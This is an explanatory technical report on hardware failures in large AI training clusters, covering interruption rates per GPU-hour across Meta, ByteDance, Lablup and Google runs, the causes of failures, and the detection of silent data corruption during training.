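# Hardware failure and fault tolerance in frontier AI training: limits on scale and signals for verification

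## Why one failed chip can stop a whole training run

Training a large language model means adjusting billions of numbers, its parameters, until the model predicts text well. AI companies do this on specialized chips, mostly Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of them, running as one job for weeks or months. Chips, cables, memory and power supplies rarely fail on any single machine, but in a job of 100,000 GPUs something goes wrong dozens of times a day, and in the usual design each fault stops every chip. Engineers therefore work hard to save progress, keep machines in reserve and find the broken part quickly. How well they do this affects how large a training run can get and who can carry one out, and it may also affect what an outsider could learn about a run from its stoppages.

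### One training step

A training run repeats a short cycle, which Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many GPUs, divides into three parts. In the forward pass, the model makes predictions on a batch of text. In the backward pass, the chips compute gradients, which give the direction and size of the change to each parameter that would have improved the predictions. In the optimizer step, the chips apply those changes. Recent models use batches of roughly 4 to 60 million tokens (word fragments). *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes training at Meta at close to the largest documented scale, where a normal step (one full cycle) takes about 20 seconds.

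Each training step starts from the parameters the previous step produced, so the steps must run in order. Developers speed up a run by splitting the work within each step across many chips, which they can do in several ways.

Data parallelism is the simplest way to divide training among chips. Every chip holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different slice of the batch. The chips then average their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, and each applies the same update to its copy. Memory limits how large the model can be. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online book *How To Scale Your Model*, estimates that a TPU with 96 gigabytes of memory can hold about 9 billion parameters this way. Hugging Face estimates that a model with 405 billion parameters needs 6,480 gigabytes for its parameters, gradients and optimizer state. Storing all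 of that takes 81 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before they process any text.

So developers also split the model across chips. Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers within a layer, so chips have to exchange partial results inside every layer. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few consecutive layers and passes intermediate results from one chip to the next. Context parallelism divides a long input into segments. Fully sharded data parallelism, a variant of data parallelism, has each chip store only a slice of the parameters and fetch the rest as needed. Meta used all of these at once for Llama 3, its 2024 family of models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta arranged them to match the speed of the connections between chips. Tensor parallelism needs the fastest links and usually stays within one server, while data parallelism tolerates delay and can run across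 the whole network. A replica is a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model and train it on their own share of the data. In Salpekar and colleagues' system, one replica has thousands of GPUs.

### Why all the chips wait for one

Nearly all large runs use synchronous training, in which every chip must finish each step before any can start the next. This keeps every copy of the model identical, but the job runs only as fast as its slowest chip. The chips wait for one another at the all-reduce, which averages their contributions. In a run with 16,000 GPUs, none can update its parameters until all 16,000 contributions have arrived. Meta's Llama 3 team found that one slow GPU could slow down thousands of others. If a GPU fails completely, its contribution never arrives and the others cannot continue.

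Splitting the model across chips creates more ways for one failure to stop the others. If a pipeline stage fails, the layers after it receive no input. If one chip in a tensor-parallel group fails, the rest cannot complete their shared calculation. A single failed GPU therefore reduces the usefulness of the whole tightly linked group around it, according to *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), and the larger the group, the more working chips one failure disables.

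*FailBench* (Aljbab and Barrak, 2026) tested several training set-ups on a cluster of eight GPUs by killing one worker process partway through each run. All six synchronous set-ups halted, whether they used data, pipeline or tensor parallelism or a mixture of the three, and none recovered by itself. The surviving processes waited for a message from the dead one until a timer in the training software ran out after 600 seconds, the default setting. With the timer set to 30 seconds in one of the set-ups, the surviving processes detected the failure after 30 seconds.

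Two looser designs kept going after a failure. In one, a central server accepted whatever gradients arrived within five seconds. After losing one of seven workers, it ran about 14% slower, roughly the lost worker's share. In the other, each chip averaged its parameters only with its neighbors, and the remaining chips continued training within half a second of the failure. A test on eight GPUs is limited evidence of performance losses at frontier scale, and Aljbab and Barrak claim only that the pattern of which designs halt carries over. That pattern matters here because it shows that the communication scheme causes the stoppage, leaving working chips with nothing to do.

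The remaining GPUs can't simply continue without the failed one. Salpekar and colleagues note that the software that carries messages between GPUs typically needs the full list of participants at the start, so after a failure every GPU has to set up its connections again and return to the last saved state.

### Interruptions, restarts and lost time

An interruption is any unplanned stop of the training job, whether or not a chip has failed. *Leto* (2026), a paper on restarting jobs in place, separates faults that require a reset, repair or replacement from those after which training can resume on the same machines, such as a network link that drops out briefly and leaves processes hanging. It cites two production studies. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, while in a study of 256 GPUs it resolved 73%. These rates differ too much for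 either to be safely applied to another cluster, but both show that the number of interruptions should not be read as the number of broken GPUs.

A training job can recover from an interruption by resuming from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model, the optimizer state and the position in the training data. The chips must then repeat any training done since that checkpoint. With a checkpoint every hour, a fault at a random moment forces the chips to repeat half an hour of work on average. Saving more often reduces the repeated work, but each save takes time.

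Restart time is the time from the fault to the next productive training step. It includes noticing the fault, finding a replacement machine, reconnecting the chips and loading the checkpoint. The time spent repeating lost work is counted separately.

Effective training time is the share of a job's running time spent on training progress that is kept. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a synchronous job on 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, and they found in experiments that recovery takes up to 10 minutes. If recovery takes the full 10 minutes, 8 of every 18 minutes are left for training, or 44%. This figure subtracts only recovery time, and would be lower if it also subtracted time spent repeating lost work.

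Goodput generally means useful training output as a share of what the hardware could produce, but sources disagree about what counts as useful. Google's *Machine Learning Fleet Efficiency* (2025) splits it into three parts. Scheduling goodput is the share of time in which all the chips a job needs are available together. Runtime goodput covers losses while the job runs, such as slow data loading or inefficient checkpointing. Program goodput measures how well the code uses the chips' arithmetic capacity. The choice of definition matters a lot. Llama 3's largest training run was healthy, with more than 90% effective training time, yet its GPUs did only about 41% of the arithmetic they were theoretically capable of.

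Comparisons between companies have the same problem. In his notes on the reliability of very large computers, Lockwood lists Llama 3's 90% and a goodput of 85 to 97% for Google's Gemini in one row headed "job uptime", although the two companies reported different measures. He also defines a stricter measure, forward progress, which excludes time spent writing checkpoints and repeating lost work. He says it is very hard to measure without direct knowledge of the application.

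### How interruptions grow with the number of chips

Suppose that each GPU, together with its share of the servers and cables around it, causes an interruption at a constant rate of λ per hour, independently of all the others. The chance that one GPU causes no trouble for t hours is then e^(−λt). For N GPUs the chances multiply, which gives e^(−Nλt). The whole job thus behaves like a single component that fails N times as often, and the mean time between interruptions is

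T = 1 / (Nλ) = H / N

where H = 1/λ is the number of GPU-hours per interruption. H is the natural unit for comparing clusters, since it takes their size out of the comparison.

A common value for H is 50,000. It comes from *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, and is based on Meta's report of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs. Those interruptions include software bugs, network faults and unplanned maintenance, so 50,000 is the average number of GPU-hours between interruptions in a cluster of this kind, and is weak evidence of how long a chip lasts. Epoch AI's description of the figure as one H100, the Nvidia chip that Meta used, failing about once in six years is therefore too narrow.

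The formula then gives the following, by simple division:

| GPUs in the job | Mean time between interruptions | Interruptions per day |
|---|---|---|
| 8 (one server) | 260 days | 0.004 |
| 1,024 | 2 days | 0.5 |
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 8 |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 48 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 480 |

These are averages, and the actual gaps between interruptions vary widely, but long gaps are unlikely at large scale. At 16,384 GPUs, the chance of a full day without an interruption is about one in 2,600.

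A training run that needs a fixed amount of computing has the same expected number of interruptions on a cluster of any size, because that number depends only on GPU-hours. Meta's 54 days on 16,384 GPUs came to about 21 million GPU-hours. On 100,000 GPUs, the same work would take about nine days and still have about 420 interruptions. But each interruption would idle six times as many chips for at least as long, so it would waste at least six times as many GPU-hours.

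The bottom rows of the table are now realistic. In Epoch AI's data, the capacity of the largest AI data center rose from the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026, and it is projected to exceed a million in July 2026. If training runs keep growing on trend, the largest could use around 2.5 million H100 equivalents within two years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. But an H100 equivalent measures computing power, and one newer chip can count as several, so a million equivalents means fewer than a million chips that can fail, though each is more complicated. A data center also may not use all its chips for one job.

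### Where the simple formula goes wrong

The formula assumes a constant failure rate, which new hardware does not have. Engineers traditionally draw failure rates over a machine's life as a bathtub curve: high at first, as manufacturing and installation defects appear, then low and flat, then high again with wear. Meta reports that servers lose contact with their GPUs mostly in early life, and that bad network cables also show up then. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models on a cluster that had not yet entered production, which it says made faulty GPUs more likely. *SIGMA* (2025) describes frequent disruptions on an entirely new type of accelerator, many of a kind that alarms designed for mature platforms failed to catch. None of these reports quantifies the effect, but Epoch AI chose Meta's cluster partly because it had settled into a stable phase, so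 50,000 GPU-hours is probably too high for a cluster in its first months.

The failure rate in the middle of the bathtub curve may not be constant either. *AIReSim* (2026), which presents a simulator of cluster failures, argues that modern hardware has become too complex to test thoroughly at the start, so defects that early testing once caught now surface in normal operation. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites a cluster of 16,000 older Nvidia GPUs whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time. With the same variation, a cluster interrupted every 30 minutes at its lowest failure rate would be interrupted about every four minutes at its highest.

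Faults also cluster in bad machines. In a job on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from corrupted calculations to just seven servers. Had those faults struck at random among thousands of servers, they would have hit close to 37 different ones. The time between failures is still inversely related to cluster size, since the machines' separate failure rates add up. But H is not fixed, because an operator can raise it noticeably by finding and removing a handful of servers that fail repeatedly.

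Failures are also not independent when machines share a part. If a rack loses power or a switch fails, the job loses many chips together. This counts as only one interruption, but the job needs many replacements at once, and any backup copies held in neighboring machines may be lost along with the originals. Epoch AI's model leaves out power outages, fires and storms, so its conclusions about scale apply to chips that fail one by one.

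### Why an outsider might want to check

Governments may one day agree on rules for frontier AI, for example that a model must pass certain safety tests before wide release. Few states would hold back on a rival's promise alone, which is why Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect such agreements to depend on verification. A verifier is an outside party that checks whether an operator's use of chips matches what the operator declared or agreed to. It must confirm that the declared computing was what the operator says it was, and that no large undeclared computing took place, whether in a known data center or a hidden one. It must also do this without acquiring the model, the data or the code. Baker and colleagues limit their study to uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, which leaves out smaller users. At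 one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours, a job of that size, such as 5,000 GPUs training for 90 days, would stop and restart more than 200 times.

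## How often large training clusters fail, and which parts

The estimate of 50,000 GPU-hours per interruption comes from one training run in 2024. Rates on other clusters range from about 30,000 to 83,000. At those rates, a run on 100,000 GPUs would stop every 18 to 50 minutes. All but one of the rates below come from Meta, and they differ partly because Meta's teams counted different events.

### Counts from individual clusters

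The 50,000 estimate comes from the largest Llama 3 run, which stopped 466 times. Lockwood counts 47 of these stops as planned, for hardware and firmware updates or changes to the training, and 419 as unexpected. The unexpected stops work out to one per 50,700 GPU-hours, a more exact figure than the estimate. According to Tom's Hardware's *Faulty Nvidia H100 GPUs and HBM3 memory caused half of the failures*, automation handled all but three of the incidents, which needed significant manual work.

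Meta also analyzed 11 months of records, from 2023 and 2024, on two research clusters, RSC-1 and RSC-2. Both use Nvidia A100s, the generation before the H100. Many users share these clusters, and more than 90% of jobs fit on a single server. Meta attributed a job's failure to the infrastructure if a server dropped out, or if an automatic health check found a fault around the time the job failed. Among jobs on more than 128 GPUs, RSC-1 had 6.5 such failures per 1,000 servers per day and RSC-2 had 2.34. With eight GPUs per server, these rates equal about 29,500 and 82,000 GPU-hours per failure. On RSC-1, hardware failures affected only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of GPU time, because large jobs use most of the GPU time and are the most likely to encounter a fault.

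The lowest failure rate in a single large job is 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, which Salpekar and colleagues report for a recurring training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Assuming eight GPUs per server, that is about 83,500 GPU-hours per interruption, or about nine interruptions a day.

Meta's newest figures come from Prometheus, its cluster of hundreds of thousands of GPUs in New Albany, Ohio. Meta trained its current frontier models, Muse Wonder, there. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions during that training. Firmware fixes and other changes have since raised the figure above 54,000.

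The one failure rate from outside Meta comes from a much smaller cluster. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyzes 63 servers with 504 B200s, a newer Nvidia GPU, that trained a 102-billion-parameter model called Solar Open. Lablup, which makes software for managing such clusters, recorded 17 failures in 55 days, or one per 39,000 GPU-hours. Because there were so few failures, the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of about 24,000 to 67,000 GPU-hours per failure if failures arrive at random. Lablup also left out faults in network cards and optical cables and errors in the training software, so the job probably stopped more often than the count implies.

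ByteDance has published by far the largest count of failures. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu et al., 2025) reports 38,236 explicit and 5,948 implicit failures in three months. An explicit failure comes with an error message or another clear indicator. An implicit one shows up only as a job that hangs, slows down or produces wrong numbers. The failures come from 778,135 training jobs, but we can't calculate a failure rate without the GPU-hours those jobs used.

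The failures in the paper's incident table add up to slightly more, 39,687 explicit and 6,096 implicit. The lower numbers may cover only failures that ByteDance's automated system identified, since the paper credits that system with finding them. The table also lists 9,582 manual restarts (17% of all incidents), in which engineers stopped a job to change its code or data. One job on 1,000 GPUs went through 28 runs in 10 days, averaging about 8,600 GPU-hours per run, but some of those restarts were also deliberate.

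Meta's planners use a rate of their own for clusters built from racks of 72 GPUs. Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani (2026), in *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs*, assume that each of a rack's 36 two-GPU trays fails once in 20,000 hours, and that the rack as a whole fails once in 10,000 hours. One rack then has

36 / 20,000 + 1 / 10,000 = 0.0019 failures per hour,

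which comes to 72 / 0.0019, or about 37,900 GPU-hours per failure. This is an input to a model, though Quirk and colleagues present it as Meta's production configuration.

The table gives these rates in the same unit. Meta published the two Prometheus figures in GPU-hours, and the others are calculated by dividing the counts above. The last column assumes each rate would hold at 100,000 GPUs.

| Cluster or job | GPUs | Events counted | GPU-hours per interruption | Interval at 100,000 GPUs |
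|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta RSC-1, 2023–24 | A100, jobs above 128 GPUs | Infrastructure failures | 29,500 | 18 min |
| Meta RSC-2, 2023–24 | A100, jobs above 128 GPUs | Infrastructure failures | 82,000 | 49 min |
| Llama 3, 2024 | 16,384 H100s | All unexpected stops | 50,700 | 30 min |
| Meta's recurring job | About 32,000 | All unexpected stops | 83,500 | 50 min |
| Meta's figure for 100,000 GPUs | About 100,000 | Failures, basis unclear | 30,000 | 18 min |
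| Lablup, 2025 | 504 B200s | Failures visible to its monitoring | 39,000 | 23 min |
| Prometheus, Muse Wonder training | Number in the job not stated | Interruptions | 47,000 | 28 min |
| Prometheus, after later fixes | Not stated | Interruptions | Above 54,000 | Over 32 min |
| Meta's planning assumption | Racks of 72 | Assumed hardware failures | 37,900 | 23 min |

### Why the rates disagree

The widest disagreement is within a paper by Salpekar and colleagues. Their failure rate for 32,000 GPUs implies a failure every 50 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, but they give the interval at that size as 18 minutes. They first call the 18 minutes an estimate from Meta's studies and later attribute it to production data.

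Meta probably projected the 18-minute figure from older records of A100s in a research cluster, RSC-1, and did not measure it on a job of 100,000 GPUs. RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day. At that rate, the 12,500 servers that hold 100,000 GPUs would have 81 failures a day, or one every 17.7 minutes, though the match could be a coincidence.

The 32,000-GPU job lost 3 to 5% of its time to failures, which also fits the better rate. At nine interruptions a day, each one took five to eight minutes, which is plausible for a restart. At one interruption per 30,000 GPU-hours, the job would have stopped about 26 times a day and lost only two or three minutes each time, but the first training step after a restart can alone take longer than that.

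The choice of failure rate matters because Salpekar and colleagues' estimate of 44% effective training time at 100,000 GPUs is based on a failure every 18 minutes. With the same ten-minute recovery, effective training time would be 80% if failures came every 50 minutes, and about 64% at the Prometheus rate. A job that spans several buildings may well fail more often per GPU than one on 32,000 GPUs, so the Prometheus rate is probably the safest of the three for a new 100,000-GPU cluster.

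In Meta's A100 records, jobs on 1,024 GPUs ran for an average of 7.9 hours before failing, which looks unusually short. Jobs on about 4,000 GPUs lasted longer, around 10 hours. The 7.9-hour average also doesn't fit Meta's projection of 1.8 hours for a job on 16,384 GPUs. A job 16 times as large should fail 16 times as often, which would be every half hour. Meta based its projection on all jobs above 128 GPUs, and the same calculation gives about 29 hours for a job on 1,024.

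One 1,024-GPU job in the records may have pulled that average down. It lost a server, restarted automatically and failed again, 35 times in all. A few loops like this would dominate the average for one job size but hardly affect the rate across all large jobs. Meta also found that failures of small jobs were less predictable, mostly because experimental use made several servers fail together. RSC-1's overall rate is therefore the better guide to large jobs.

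Some of the remaining spread comes from differing definitions, since the Llama 3 count includes interruptions not caused by hardware. Meta (2025) attributes over 66% of the interruptions it experienced with Llama 3 to hardware. Counting only those would raise the run's figure from about 51,000 GPU-hours per interruption to as much as 77,000.

Cloud companies count failures differently. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* counts every shutdown of a rented machine, plus every interruption of a customer's work that Google's systems can observe. A crash in the customer's own code could stop training without being counted.

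Some published failure rates are only illustrations. *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* (Hoffman and Smith, 2026), by two Nvidia engineers, describes a 0.01% failure rate as a daily certainty on more than 10,000 GPUs. If that means one GPU in 10,000 fails each day, the rate is one failure per 240,000 GPU-hours, almost three times the GPU-hours per failure of the best rate in the table. The 0.01% figure probably refers to GPUs that need attention, a much narrower category than everything that can stop a job.

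Interruption counts also exclude machines that slow down without stopping. Lablup cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs in which 59% of jobs on 512 to 1,024 GPUs had slow machines, and took on average about 35% longer to finish. In another study it cites, slow workers affected 42.5% of jobs and wasted 10.4% of GPU-hours. The main causes in that study were unevenly divided work and pauses in the software, so a slow worker doesn't always have a faulty chip.

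Chance explains little of the difference in failure rates between Meta's large runs. With 419 events, random variation moves the Llama 3 rate by only about 10% either way. Change over time matters far more. Over one year, RSC-1's monthly average ranged from roughly 2.5 to 17.5 failures per 1,000 servers per day, or from 77,000 to 11,000 GPU-hours per failure, which is a wider range than across all the clusters in the table.

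### GPUs, memory and links

GPUs and the memory attached to them cause most hardware interruptions. In the Llama 3 run, faulty GPUs caused 148 of the 419 unexpected stops, counting failures of NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs. High-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips mounted beside the GPU's processor, caused another 72. Data Center Dynamics' *Meta report details hundreds of GPU and HBM3 related interruptions* lists 19 from the small, fast memory inside the GPU (SRAM) and 17 from the processor that manages the GPU.

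The commonly repeated percentages for this run contain an error. Meta's table lists the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3%. The 58.7% share for all GPU problems is too low for the same reason. The four categories above already add up to 256 interruptions, or 61%.

In the job on 32,000 GPUs, HBM was the leading cause, accounting for 155 of 678 interruptions, or 22.9%. Devices on PCIe, the standard connection between a server's processor and its other parts, accounted for 18.0%, and timeouts in the communication software for 9.0%. Faulty GPU computation, previously the leading cause, dropped to 7.4%. Software bugs made up 7.1%, host maintenance 6.2%, faults in the operating system's core 5.8%, and corrupted calculations 5.5%.

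Shares like these can mislead, because one cause's share grows when another cause becomes rarer. The next table shows GPU-hours per interruption, calculated from the counts. The larger job's interruption rate and count imply that it ran for about 57 million GPU-hours, or about 74 days.

| Cause | Llama 3: interruptions | Llama 3: GPU-hours per interruption | 32,000-GPU job: interruptions | 32,000-GPU job: GPU-hours per interruption |
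|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 143,000 | 50 | 1,130,000 |
| HBM | 72 | 295,000 | 155 | 365,000 |
| Software bug | 54 | 393,000 | 48 | 1,180,000 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 | 607,000 | 36 | 1,570,000 |
| GPU's internal memory (SRAM) | 19 | 1,120,000 | 8 | 7,070,000 |
| All causes | 419 | 50,700 | 678 | 83,500 |

Between the two runs, HBM's failure rate fell slightly, by an amount that chance could explain, while faulty GPUs became about eight times rarer. The drop in faulty GPUs accounts for roughly four-fifths of the overall improvement. Salpekar and colleagues credit work on specific kinds of failure and aggressive removal of GPUs that showed problems.

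The categories may not match exactly, though. Some of the PCIe faults in the later job were uncorrectable errors reported by GPUs, which Meta might earlier have listed as faulty GPUs. Even if we count all 122 PCIe faults as GPU faults, the rate of GPU faults still fell by more than half.

CPUs are much more reliable than AI chips. Only two CPUs failed in the 54 days of the Llama 3 run. Lockwood also describes a 2018 job that Sandia, a US national laboratory, ran on about 19,000 CPU-only machines of the Trinity supercomputer. The job had six hardware failures in three days. That is up to 229,000 machine-hours per failure, or less if the program did not run the whole time. The Llama 3 run, on servers with eight GPUs each, had a hardware interruption about every 9,600 server-hours. Meta suggests that AI chips are less reliable than CPUs because they are more complex, and that the limited data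 the chips output about their condition adds to the problem.

On Lablup's newer machines, the links between GPUs failed most often, with NVLink errors accounting for 5 of the 17 failures. Memory errors, GPUs that their server could no longer detect, and servers that stopped responding accounted for two each. Ten of the 17 failures produced a numbered fault code from Nvidia's driver, and for all ten Nvidia recommends first restarting the program, resetting the GPU or rebooting the server. Some parts may still have needed replacing later, but most of these failures did not start with a chip that had permanently stopped working.

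In the newest clusters, a rare fault can also disable many GPUs at once. Under Quirk and colleagues' planning assumptions, faults affecting a whole rack make up only 5% of failures. But each disables 72 GPUs, while a tray failure disables two, so rack faults account for two-thirds of the GPUs lost to failures.

### Symptoms are easier to count than causes

Two studies of ByteDance's clusters show how much classification affects the reported causes of failure. In Wan and colleagues' table, GPU memory errors make up 0.3% of incidents. In an earlier ByteDance study of the Minder monitoring system, reproduced by Lablup, errors caught by the memory's error-correcting code make up 38.9%.

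The hardware has probably not changed that much. Wan and colleagues sorted incidents by symptom, and their largest group, at 36.1%, is "CUDA error", a general failure message from Nvidia's GPU software. Both memory faults and programming mistakes can produce it. Their data also cover every training job on the platform, so they include many problems that have little to do with GPUs, such as overloaded CPUs (11.0%), servers running out of ordinary memory (10.1%) and full disks (5.0%).

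ByteDance traced some symptoms to their causes in one month of jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs. Of 62 illegal memory accesses, in which a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, 41 came from users' code and 21 from the infrastructure, so an engineer can't tell the cause from the error message alone. Infrastructure caused 21 of the 26 cases in which jobs hung.

Meta's engineers similarly warn that a communication timeout shows that some chips stopped responding, which can look like a network fault even when the software has deadlocked. On the A100 clusters, many hardware failures had no identified cause, often because the server had stopped responding and could not report what was wrong.

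The share of interruptions due to hardware is uncertain for the same reason, and can only be placed somewhere between two-thirds and four-fifths in these runs. For Llama 3, one Meta source gives over 66% and Quirk and colleagues give more than 70%. Salpekar and colleagues give 78% for the 32,000-GPU job, but the rows in their table that name a physical part or corrupted calculations add up to only 65%. Reaching 78% requires counting ambiguous events, such as operating-system faults and unexplained reboots, as hardware. Some apparent hardware faults also began in software, including a firmware bug that caused a growing number of storage drives to stop accepting data.

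### New hardware and maturing clusters

Meta's runs suggest that reliability improves within a generation of hardware and then drops when the next one arrives. GPU-hours per interruption rose from about 51,000 in the Llama 3 run to 83,500 in the 32,000-GPU job. They fell to 47,000 on Prometheus, which has new racks of 72 tightly linked GPUs, before later fixes raised them above 54,000. The jobs differed in size and perhaps in what Meta counted as an interruption, so the drop may not be entirely due to the new hardware. Each new GPU also does more work than an H100, so the same amount of training takes fewer GPU-hours and may have fewer interruptions even if there are fewer GPU-hours between them.

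New machines bring software problems as well as faulty parts. When Lablup's cluster began training on B200s, Triton, a tool that turns model code into GPU instructions, did not yet support the version of Nvidia's software the cluster needed. Testing a few machines before a run can't uncover every early fault. When the cluster ran at its full size of about 60 servers, reading data from storage became a bottleneck, although tests on two to four servers had shown no problem. Engineers from five organizations had to combine their monitoring data to find the cause.

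Later improvement is uneven because operators remove one cause of failure at a time and others take its place. On RSC-1, a driver bug caused most job failures in late 2023, until engineers fixed it. In spring 2024, a new health check began taking servers out of service when they lost their connection to shared storage, and this became a leading cause of failures. That summer, a handful of servers with bad network links raised the failure rate on both A100 clusters. The causes also changed in the 32,000-GPU job, where PCIe faults became the second-largest cause after being negligible in the job's previous version.

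Better monitoring can make a cluster look less reliable. When Meta added health checks to its A100 clusters, the measured failure rate tended to rise, because the checks exposed faults that had probably been there all along. A rising rate in a cluster's first year may therefore mean the operator is getting better at finding problems, and an operator with little monitoring may report few hardware failures because it can't identify them.

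Some machines stay unreliable however old the cluster is. Across 224 training sessions over 73 days, Lablup's operators repeatedly left certain servers out of jobs. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions, compared with about 5% if exclusions had been spread evenly. The operators excluded at least two of the three because they had become slow, often with no error code, and noticed the slowdowns only by comparing training speeds between sessions.

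## Silent data corruption: wrong results without a crash

A faulty chip usually stops a training run, but some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the hardware raises no error. In Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs, silent data corruption and other numerical faults caused only 37 of 678 interruptions. But those were among the hardest to trace, and the count excludes any corruption that nobody noticed.

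Silent data corruption is older than large language models. Meta, then called Facebook, began investigating it in 2018, and *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that the company had found hundreds of CPUs that caused it. Radiation can flip a bit in a healthy chip, but Meta also found reproducible errors that came from the chips themselves. In 2021, Google also traced similar errors to manufacturing defects in CPU cores. It detected them more often than software engineers expect, according to *Calibrating the Checksum* (2026).

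### How a circuit gives a wrong number

With each tick of a chip's clock, signals pass through a chain of transistors, and a small storage cell at the end records the result. If a transistor or wire has partly degraded, the signal can arrive too late, and the cell records a wrong value. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) explains that such faults tend to appear only at certain voltages and clock speeds, so a faulty circuit can give correct results most of the time. Other defects permanently hold one point in a circuit at 0 or 1. Both types can result from manufacturing flaws that factory tests missed, weak parts that fail early in use, or wear.

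The errors can be very rare. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same matrix multiplication 920,000 times on a faulty GPU at ByteDance. The GPU almost always returned the correct value, −8.58 × 10²⁰, but occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity.

The size of an error depends on which bit is wrong. Chips store numbers in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for the digits and others for the exponent, which sets the scale. In an example from Tyagi and colleagues, a wrong exponent bit turns 3.141 into 3,248, while a wrong bit among the digits reduces precision only slightly.

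Error-correcting memory can't catch a wrong calculation. It stores a few extra bits with each piece of data, which typically let it correct one flipped bit and detect two. But those bits are computed from whatever value the memory receives, so if the arithmetic circuits produce a wrong number, the memory stores it with matching check bits and returns it unchanged. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters and found no link between corruption and the memory's error counts. Clock speeds and temperatures also looked normal. Memory can also cause corruption. Lei and colleagues found a GPU in which one bit of a stored value flipped before the chip read it back, and the error correction, which should fix a single flipped bit, did not activate.

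Testing chips before deployment catches only some of these faults. Zheng and colleagues found that a quarter of the faults they recorded appeared in those tests, while 40% appeared around a year after deployment. The manufacturer's analysis suggests that sustained heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance.

### How one error reaches every chip

In a training job, a wrong number can reach every chip at the all-reduce, where the replicas average their gradients. If one of R replicas has an error of e in a gradient, the average is off by e/R. With 100 replicas, an error of 10 million shifts the average by 100,000, and every replica then applies the same wrong update. Wan and colleagues point out that averaging also hides where the error came from. The copies of the model remain identical, so comparing them won't reveal the fault.

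Developers usually limit the damage with gradient clipping. When the combined size of the gradients, G, exceeds a limit, τ, clipping multiplies each gradient by τ/G. One enormous value makes G enormous, so the correct gradients shrink to almost nothing. If G is infinite, the factor is zero. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out that the whole job then loses its work on that step. The optimizer still moves the model in the direction of earlier steps.

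### Meta's search for bad servers

Some of the corruption in Meta's 32,000-GPU job appeared as NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation such as infinity minus infinity). Meta found other cases only when it evaluated the model. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions to the seven servers through investigations that lasted from several hours to several days. In one case, the values of 32 consecutive parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. All 32 belonged to a single expert, a part of the model that processes only some of the text. The engineers looked up which server held that expert and used diagnostic tools to identify the faulty machine.

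Meta also built a test for servers that corrupt data only occasionally. It relies on healthy chips producing identical results, down to the last bit, when they do identical work. Normal training does not guarantee this. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and GPUs don't always add in the same order. Meta's test removes those differences:

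1. Each server runs a small training job by itself, with the same data at every step.
2. Engineers force every operation to give the same output for the same input. They turn off optimizations in the code for attention (the part of the model that relates words to one another), make Nvidia's cuDNN library use only deterministic algorithms, and switch off the tuner that looks for the fastest algorithm.
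3. After a fixed number of steps, each server saves a checkpoint.
4. Engineers compare the checkpoints from the same GPU position across many runs. Healthy machines match exactly, so a checkpoint that differs from the rest points to a faulty one.

Tests can still miss a rare fault. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a GPU they knew to be faulty, and the loss (the prediction error that training reduces) differed in only one run. At that rate, engineers would need 35 runs for an even chance of seeing a difference. Meta's test should do better because it compares whole checkpoints, where a small error shows up before it affects the loss. But some faults are far rarer. Among the GPUs that Zheng and colleagues confirmed as defective, the share of repeated runs with a wrong result ranged from 100% down to one in 100 million. They estimate that repeating the training job in software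 to find a GPU that fails in 0.01% of runs would take nearly three times as much computing as the full training run.

How much determinism slows training depends on how developers achieve it. Meta's test turns off features meant to make training faster, so it probably runs slower than normal training, but it needs only one server at a time. ByteDance keeps its main training jobs deterministic throughout. Zheng and colleagues measured a difference in step time of less than 0.01%, and determinism cut debugging time by 70%. The main burden was engineering work. ByteDance rewrote some of its GPU code and made chips always combine their results in the same order, even when a network fault would normally make the software change it. A developer who only switches on the deterministic settings in standard software may see a larger slowdown.

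### Catching corruption during a run

Google has used deterministic replay since the first Gemini models. *Gemini* (2023) reports that Google expected corruption to affect training at that scale every week or two. Google also scanned idle and spare machines for faulty chips. Even so, finding the bad machine in its earlier large runs could take many hours, and Google then had to repeat many steps that might have been corrupt.

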